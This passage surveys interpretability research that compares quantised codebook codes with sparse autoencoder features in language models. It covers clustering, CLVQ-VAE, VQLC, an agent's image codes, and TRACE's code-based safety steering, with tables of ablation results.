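The attention scores can reveal roles that no list of tokens would show. In Gemma 2 9B, 54% of features directed more than 95% of their simulated attention to just ten other features in at least one head, compared with 10% in Llama. In every layer tested, ablating such features changed the real attention pattern more than ablating controls did in at least 93% of pairs. However, the simulation computes attention over every feature in the SAE at once, while only a small fraction are active on a real token. It also covers only the next attention layer, so it misses features that act through MLPs or later layers. Someone would still have to interpret the ten features to explain what the original feature attends to.

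Token lists have their own limitations. The spelling test favours variants such as "http" and "https" over words that share only a topic, such as "mortar" and "limestone". The input list scores each token separately, so for the feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the list could show "stop" but not the condition.

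## Are quantised codes easier to interpret than sparse features?

Quantised codes look easier to interpret than sparse features, although most methods for describing and scoring codes come from work on sparse features. A codebook can represent each token with a single code, and researchers can list the tokens a code covers without choosing a cutoff. The drawback is that one code has to represent everything about a token. The few experiments that compare the two kinds of code directly don't treat them the same way.

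### One code per token

To find out what a model represents at each token of a ten-token sentence, a reader would have to look up ten entries if a codebook has one active code per token. If an SAE has 50 active features per token, the reader would have to look up 500 entries, each with its own strength.

A token has many properties at once, which makes it difficult to represent with a single code. Suppose each token has one of ten topics, one of ten grammatical roles, and a positive or negative tone. An SAE could represent these properties with 10 + 10 + 2 = 22 features, three of them active on each token. A codebook with one active code per token would need 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 codes to distinguish every combination. Another property with three values would raise the totals to 25 features and 600 codes. A codebook of 400 would have to merge some combinations, and a merged code is hard to describe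 in one phrase. Codebook Features eased this problem by using several codes at once, but this gives the reader more to interpret at each token.

On-or-off codes also have arbitrary boundaries. With the codes (4, 0), (0, 4) and (−2, 2) from the earlier example, the activations (2.1, 2) and (2, 2.1) are almost identical but get different codes. Researchers affect where the boundaries fall when they choose the number of codes, but they don't set the boundaries directly.

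### Clusters of activations

Before anyone trained codebooks on language models, researchers got similar groups by clustering activations. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) sorted about 210,000 word vectors from BERT into 1,000 clusters per layer. Their algorithm starts with every vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair that least increases the spread within clusters.

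Three annotators read 279 clusters from BERT's final layer, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 of them (87.1%) meaningful. Some clusters were surprisingly specific, such as one of decimal numbers used as percentages and a neighbouring one of decimal numbers used for sums of money. Others could be described in more than one way, such as a cluster of superlative adjectives that all end in "est". Although people can name most of these clusters, the annotation doesn't show whether BERT uses them.

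*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) introduces LACOAT, a method that uses such clusters to explain individual predictions. It finds the words that most influenced a prediction, matches each one to a cluster from the training data, and prompts ChatGPT to describe what the input and the cluster have in common. Four annotators rated the results for 50 inputs. The clusters helped them understand the predictions, but they mostly rated ChatGPT's text as neither helping nor hindering. The text was mostly helpful when the model's prediction was right. When the prediction was wrong, ChatGPT usually wrote that it saw no relationship.

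Hierarchical clustering also needs the distance between every pair of vectors. Dalvi and colleagues estimate that this takes about 400 GB of memory for 200,000 vectors, which rules out large corpora.

### A codebook between two layers

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* replaces the clusters with a trained codebook. Codebook Features fine-tuned the language model to work with its codes, but this method, CLVQ-VAE, leaves the model alone and trains only on its recorded activations:

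1. Take a word's activation x at a lower layer, such as layer 8 of RoBERTa.
2. Mix it with a learned transformation of itself, z = (1 − α)x + α LN(Wx + b). LN is layer normalisation, and α is learned but can't exceed 0.5, so z stays close to the original.
3. Replace z with the nearest of 400 codes. (During training, the method samples from the five nearest, which spreads the tokens over more codes.)
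4. Have a six-layer transformer predict the activations at a higher layer, such as layer 12, from the sequence of codes.

Adjacent layers carry much of the same information, and predicting a later layer is meant to make the codes keep the part that lasts.

The decoder can use the unquantised vectors from step 2 as well as the codes. This eases the main objection to quantised codes, since a code no longer has to hold all the information. But it also means that the decoder could predict the later layer accurately even if the codes lacked the necessary information. Removing the decoder's access to these vectors made the codes more alike in eight of nine settings.

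### Removing a code from a probe's input

To test the codes, the researchers find the word that most influenced a prediction and look up its code c. They then remove the code's direction from s, a vector that represents the whole sentence:

s′ = s − (s · c / ‖c‖²) c

They give s′ to a probe, a small classifier trained on unaltered sentence vectors, and measure how much its accuracy falls. The language model never runs with the altered vector. A large drop therefore shows that the probe relies on the direction, which is weaker evidence than an intervention on the model itself.

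The table gives the drop as a percentage of the probe's original accuracy. The last column takes the better result from two SAEs, one trained on a single layer and the other across layers:

| Task | Model | Clustering | Single-layer codebook | CLVQ-VAE | Better SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 28.6 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 74.7 |
| Film reviews | BERT | 6.0 | 7.6 | 35.6 | 43.5 |
| Film reviews | Llama 2 7B | 14.1 | 11.3 | 13.3 | 0.3 |
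| Film reviews | Qwen2.5-3B | 22.8 | 29.6 | 30.0 | 1.9 |
| Toxic comments | RoBERTa | 38.3 | 1.1 | 32.8 | −0.6 |
| Toxic comments | BERT | 15.8 | 10.2 | 18.0 | 7.3 |
| Toxic comments | Llama 2 7B | 7.5 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| Toxic comments | Qwen2.5-3B | 23.6 | 28.8 | 30.1 | 0.3 |
| News topics | RoBERTa | 46.7 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 81.8 |
| News topics | BERT | 10.5 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 64.4 |
| News topics | Llama 2 7B | 4.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
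| News topics | Qwen2.5-3B | 15.0 | 19.3 | 15.1 | 0.3 |

CLVQ-VAE has the largest drop in 5 of the 12 settings, more than any other method. Its best-known result is the 93.2% drop for RoBERTa on film reviews, but a single-layer codebook reaches 92.8%, so the cross-layer design adds almost nothing there. The design made a clear difference in two other settings, BERT on film reviews and RoBERTa on toxic comments. For Llama on news, removing the code hardly affected the probe.

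The 93.2% drop left the probe with 5.9% accuracy on a choice between two answers. If the altered vectors contained no information about sentiment, the probe would be right about half the time, so they must still contain the sentiment, with its sign reversed.

For example, suppose a probe classifies a review as positive when the second coordinate of its vector is above zero. The review's vector is (10, 1), and its code is (10, 2), which is more strongly positive. Removing the code's direction from the vector leaves about (0.19, −0.96), which the probe classifies as negative. Removing the direction of a negative code, (10, −2), would instead leave about (0.58, 2.88), which the probe would still classify as positive.

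As a control, the researchers removed a different code that was in use elsewhere. Removing the assigned code did more damage in eight of nine settings, so the effect is at least partly specific to that code. However, for RoBERTa on news, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 9.9% when they removed the assigned code and to 28.6% when they removed a different one, so most of the damage did not depend on which code they removed. This is probably because the codes in that setting point in very similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.906.

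### What judges made of the codes

Four language models rated how well each method's words or sentences supported the prediction, on a scale from 1 to 3. CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89, the single-layer codebook 1.82, the cross-layer SAE 1.80 and clustering 1.68, all below 2, the rating for "fair". The abstract says that the judges ranked CLVQ-VAE's concepts first in 66.7% of comparisons, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons with other methods that CLVQ-VAE won on average ratings. The judges agreed poorly with one another on news.

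Fourteen annotators looked at word clouds from CLVQ-VAE and from clustering for 19 film-review sentences, and guessed the sentiment that the model had predicted. Their guesses matched the model 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with clustering, compared with about 50% by chance. Each method received 266 answers, but the annotators agreed almost perfectly on the CLVQ-VAE clouds, so the effective sample is closer to 19, with about 15 correct for CLVQ-VAE and 10 for clustering. The study didn't include an SAE, so it doesn't show whether quantised codes are easier to interpret than sparse features.

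Codes also score better on the task if they follow the model's label, as many of these do. In RoBERTa, the word "entertainment" gets one code in a negative review and another in a positive one. 91% of the tokens assigned to the first code come from negative reviews, and 97% of those assigned to the second come from positive reviews. A description based on the words alone would not capture this difference.

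### VQLC and its rivals

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler design called VQLC. It assigns each activation from the model's last layer to one of 400 codes and rebuilds the activation from that code alone. After training, it averages the vectors assigned to each code and lists the tokens they came from.

VQLC's main advantage is that it uses less memory. With 500,000 token vectors from Qwen2.5-3B, VQLC peaked at 2.54 GB and K-Means, a standard clustering method, at 17.52 GB. LACOAT's hierarchical clustering took 229 GB for 200,000 vectors and failed on larger sets. VQLC took about nine minutes, compared with seven for K-Means. VQLC saves memory by processing the data in small batches, but K-Means can also run in batches, so the gap may come more from the implementation than from the use of codebooks.

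Yu and colleagues' ablation test removes a code's direction from the last-layer vector that determines the model's answer, then measures the change in the model's confidence. This improves on the probe test because it measures the model's own output, although no layers remain to process the edited vector. VQLC caused the largest change in 7 of 12 settings, often by a small margin. For RoBERTa on news, the changes were 0.726 for VQLC, 0.722 for LACOAT and 0.718 for K-Means. VQLC's clearest lead was for Llama on toxic comments, where it caused a change of 0.123, compared with 0.080 and 0.050 for the other two methods.

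Three language models also ranked the explanations from 1 (best) to 3. VQLC had the best average rank in 8 of 12 settings, but the ranks and the ablations don't always agree. For Llama on news, VQLC had a slight lead on ablation while the judges put K-Means far ahead, with an average rank of 1.19 compared with 2.08 for VQLC. (They also agreed with one another least in that setting.)

### Unused, duplicate and unstable codes

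Codebooks often use some codes heavily and others hardly at all. Researchers measure this with perplexity, exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ), where pⱼ is the share of tokens assigned to code j. Four equally common codes have a perplexity of 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. In a test with RoBERTa on film reviews, CLVQ-VAE's 400 codes had a perplexity of 139. Tripling the codebook to 1,200 codes raised perplexity only to 185, so most of the extra capacity went unused.

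Better training seems to fix the worst cases of unused codes. VQLC resets any code that goes unused for 100 training steps, and it used 397 to 399 of its 400 codes in the experiments that compared it with SAEs.

The stability of the codes is harder to judge. Scores in the CLVQ-VAE and VQLC tests usually changed little across three random seeds, but two codebooks can have similar scores and still divide the activations differently. A direct test would be to match the codes from one seed with those from another and measure how many tokens the matched codes share.

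### Why the SAE comparisons aren't equal

CLVQ-VAE caused a larger drop than the cross-layer SAE in 10 of 12 settings, including all six with Llama and Qwen. The researchers attribute this to SAEs splitting a concept across many features, and they removed ten feature directions at once to compensate. A second SAE design did little better on Llama and Qwen, apart from a 16.4% drop for Qwen on toxic comments.

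Other explanations are at least as likely. The SAE for Llama had 65,536 features but was trained on the task data, at most 16,000 texts. Heap and colleagues trained theirs on at least 100 million tokens. The methods also remove different kinds of vector. A code approximates a whole activation, including whatever all activations have in common, while the encoder direction of a sparse feature picks out one property. Removing a code can therefore remove most of the activation. In the film-review example, it cut the activation's length from about 10 to about 1.

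The comparison in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* used public SAEs trained on much more text, from *Qwen-Scope* and *Gemma Scope 2*. In the main version, Yu and colleagues assigned each token to its strongest feature, averaged the activations of all tokens with the same strongest feature, and removed that average. This turns the SAE into another clustering method and discards the rest of its features. In an appendix, they instead set a token's five strongest features to zero. The table gives the change in confidence:

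| Model | Task | VQLC | SAE as clusters | Five SAE features set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | News | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Toxic comments | 0.304 | 0.093 | 0.327 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Film reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.062 |
| Gemma 3 4B | News | 0.180 | 0.021 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Toxic comments | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Film reviews | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.013 |

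VQLC beats the clustered SAE in all six settings, but ablating the features directly has a larger effect than VQLC in two of them. VQLC was also trained on text from each task, while the SAEs had to cover language in general. A larger change in confidence doesn't make a code easier to understand. A code that meant "this review is positive" would do very well on the film test, but the reader would learn almost nothing from it about how the model reached its answer.

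The same appendix shows how much detail a single code leaves out. When the researchers treated each distinct set of five strongest features as a concept, they found 176,251 concepts in Qwen's news data, whereas VQLC sorted the same data into 399.

### Inconsistent codes in a game-playing agent

The most negative result comes from outside language modelling. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) studies IRIS, an agent that learns to predict how its environment will change. IRIS represents each image of the survival game Crafter with several codes from a codebook of 512.

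For each code, the researchers made a heatmap of the image regions that mattered most to it and cut those regions out. A consistent code should keep producing similar cut-outs, such as patches of water. They measured consistency by passing the cut-outs through an image classifier and comparing the resulting vectors. Only a handful of codes, including those for stone, grass and water, were clearly more consistent than random cut-outs, and even these had exceptions. The researchers also found that the method does not guarantee that each code has a unique meaning.

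The measurements may understate how consistent the codes are. About 90% of the heatmaps were blank and had to be discarded, and the classifier was trained on ImageNet's photographs, which look very different from Crafter's simple graphics. Even so, results from one agent in one game are enough to show that quantisation doesn't produce readable codes by itself.

Whether the problem carries over to language models depends on its cause. Eaton and colleagues point out that every vector in IRIS is computed from the whole image and that the decoder rebuilds the image from all the codes together. Nothing therefore requires water to be represented by a single code. CLVQ-VAE is similar, since its decoder receives the whole sequence and the unquantised vectors as well. VQLC is less exposed because it rebuilds each token's activation from one code. Each token also starts out as a particular word, which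 gives its code something definite to represent. The problem isn't inevitable, since the state codes in the state-machine experiment were highly consistent.

### Editing a model through its codes

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a codebook to change what a running model writes. They train 800 codes on one layer of a frozen 8-billion-parameter model, with an added loss that pushes harmful and safe responses towards different codes. Each code then gets an estimated rate of harm,

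p = (H + 10r) / (N + 10)

where N is the number of training responses that contain the code, H is how many of those are harmful, and r is the overall share of harmful responses. If r is one third and a code appears in 40 responses, 30 of them harmful, p is 0.67. (The added tens keep rare codes from getting extreme values.) TRACE treats a code as harmful if p is above r. Whenever a generated token gets a harmful code, TRACE turns its activation in the direction that leads from that code's average to the average of the nearest benign code.

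On one set of prompts that had led to harmful responses, this reduced Qwen3-8B's harmful responses from 87.3% to 30.6%. Refusals on prompts that had led to safe responses barely changed, from 24.8% to 25.4%. A competing method that adds a general "refusal" direction eliminated the harmful responses, but also made the model refuse 96.5% of the safe prompts.

This is stronger evidence than the probe test because the edits change the model's own computation. It is better evidence for the division into harmful and benign codes, which the training loss encouraged, than for the meaning of any single code. TRACE edited about 63% of the tokens in harmful responses, and Garg and colleagues warn that part of the improvement may come from degraded text. Their steering comparison doesn't include an SAE.

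### How far automatic description has come

TRACE comes closest to the methods used to describe sparse features. Garg and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 25 excerpts for each code, each ending at a token with that code, and asked it to name any pattern. They did this three times with different excerpts and kept a name only if at least two runs agreed on it.

Of the 796 codes common enough to test, 422 (53%) got a name. The named codes cover 46.4% of the tokens in the test set, but in responses that TRACE correctly flagged as harmful, codes without an agreed name made up about 76% of the average record up to the point of detection. When TRACE edited an activation, the original code and its replacement both had names only 7.9% of the time. Some names are also nearly interchangeable, such as "Instructional content for harmful activities" and "Instructional guides for illicit or harmful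 activities".

Repeating the naming with new excerpts is a useful check that many SAE studies leave out. But Gemini saw only excerpts where the code was active, and no scorer used the names to predict the codes on new text. The 53% therefore can't be compared with the detection or fuzzing scores of sparse features. Language models labelled clusters of activations as early as 2023, and LACOAT used ChatGPT to relate a cluster to one input at a time. In the CLVQ-VAE and VQLC studies, language models judged lists of words and sentences but didn't write a description for each code.

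The fairest comparisons so far are between discrete methods, either codebooks and clustering with the same number of groups on the same text, or a single-layer codebook and a cross-layer one. Codebooks do somewhat better than clustering, with many exceptions. Most of the evidence comes from one overlapping group of researchers, who developed LACOAT, CLVQ-VAE, VQLC and TRACE.

The only clear advantage of quantised codes over sparse autoencoder (SAE) features is that there are fewer of them to read. To find out whether each code is also easier to describe, researchers would need to train both methods on the same activations, with enough data for the SAE, and give the same explainer random examples of each code and feature. A scorer could then test the descriptions on new passages where the codes and features occur at their natural frequencies. Researchers should also report how much of the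 activation each method preserves, because a codebook could score better by discarding whatever is hard to describe.
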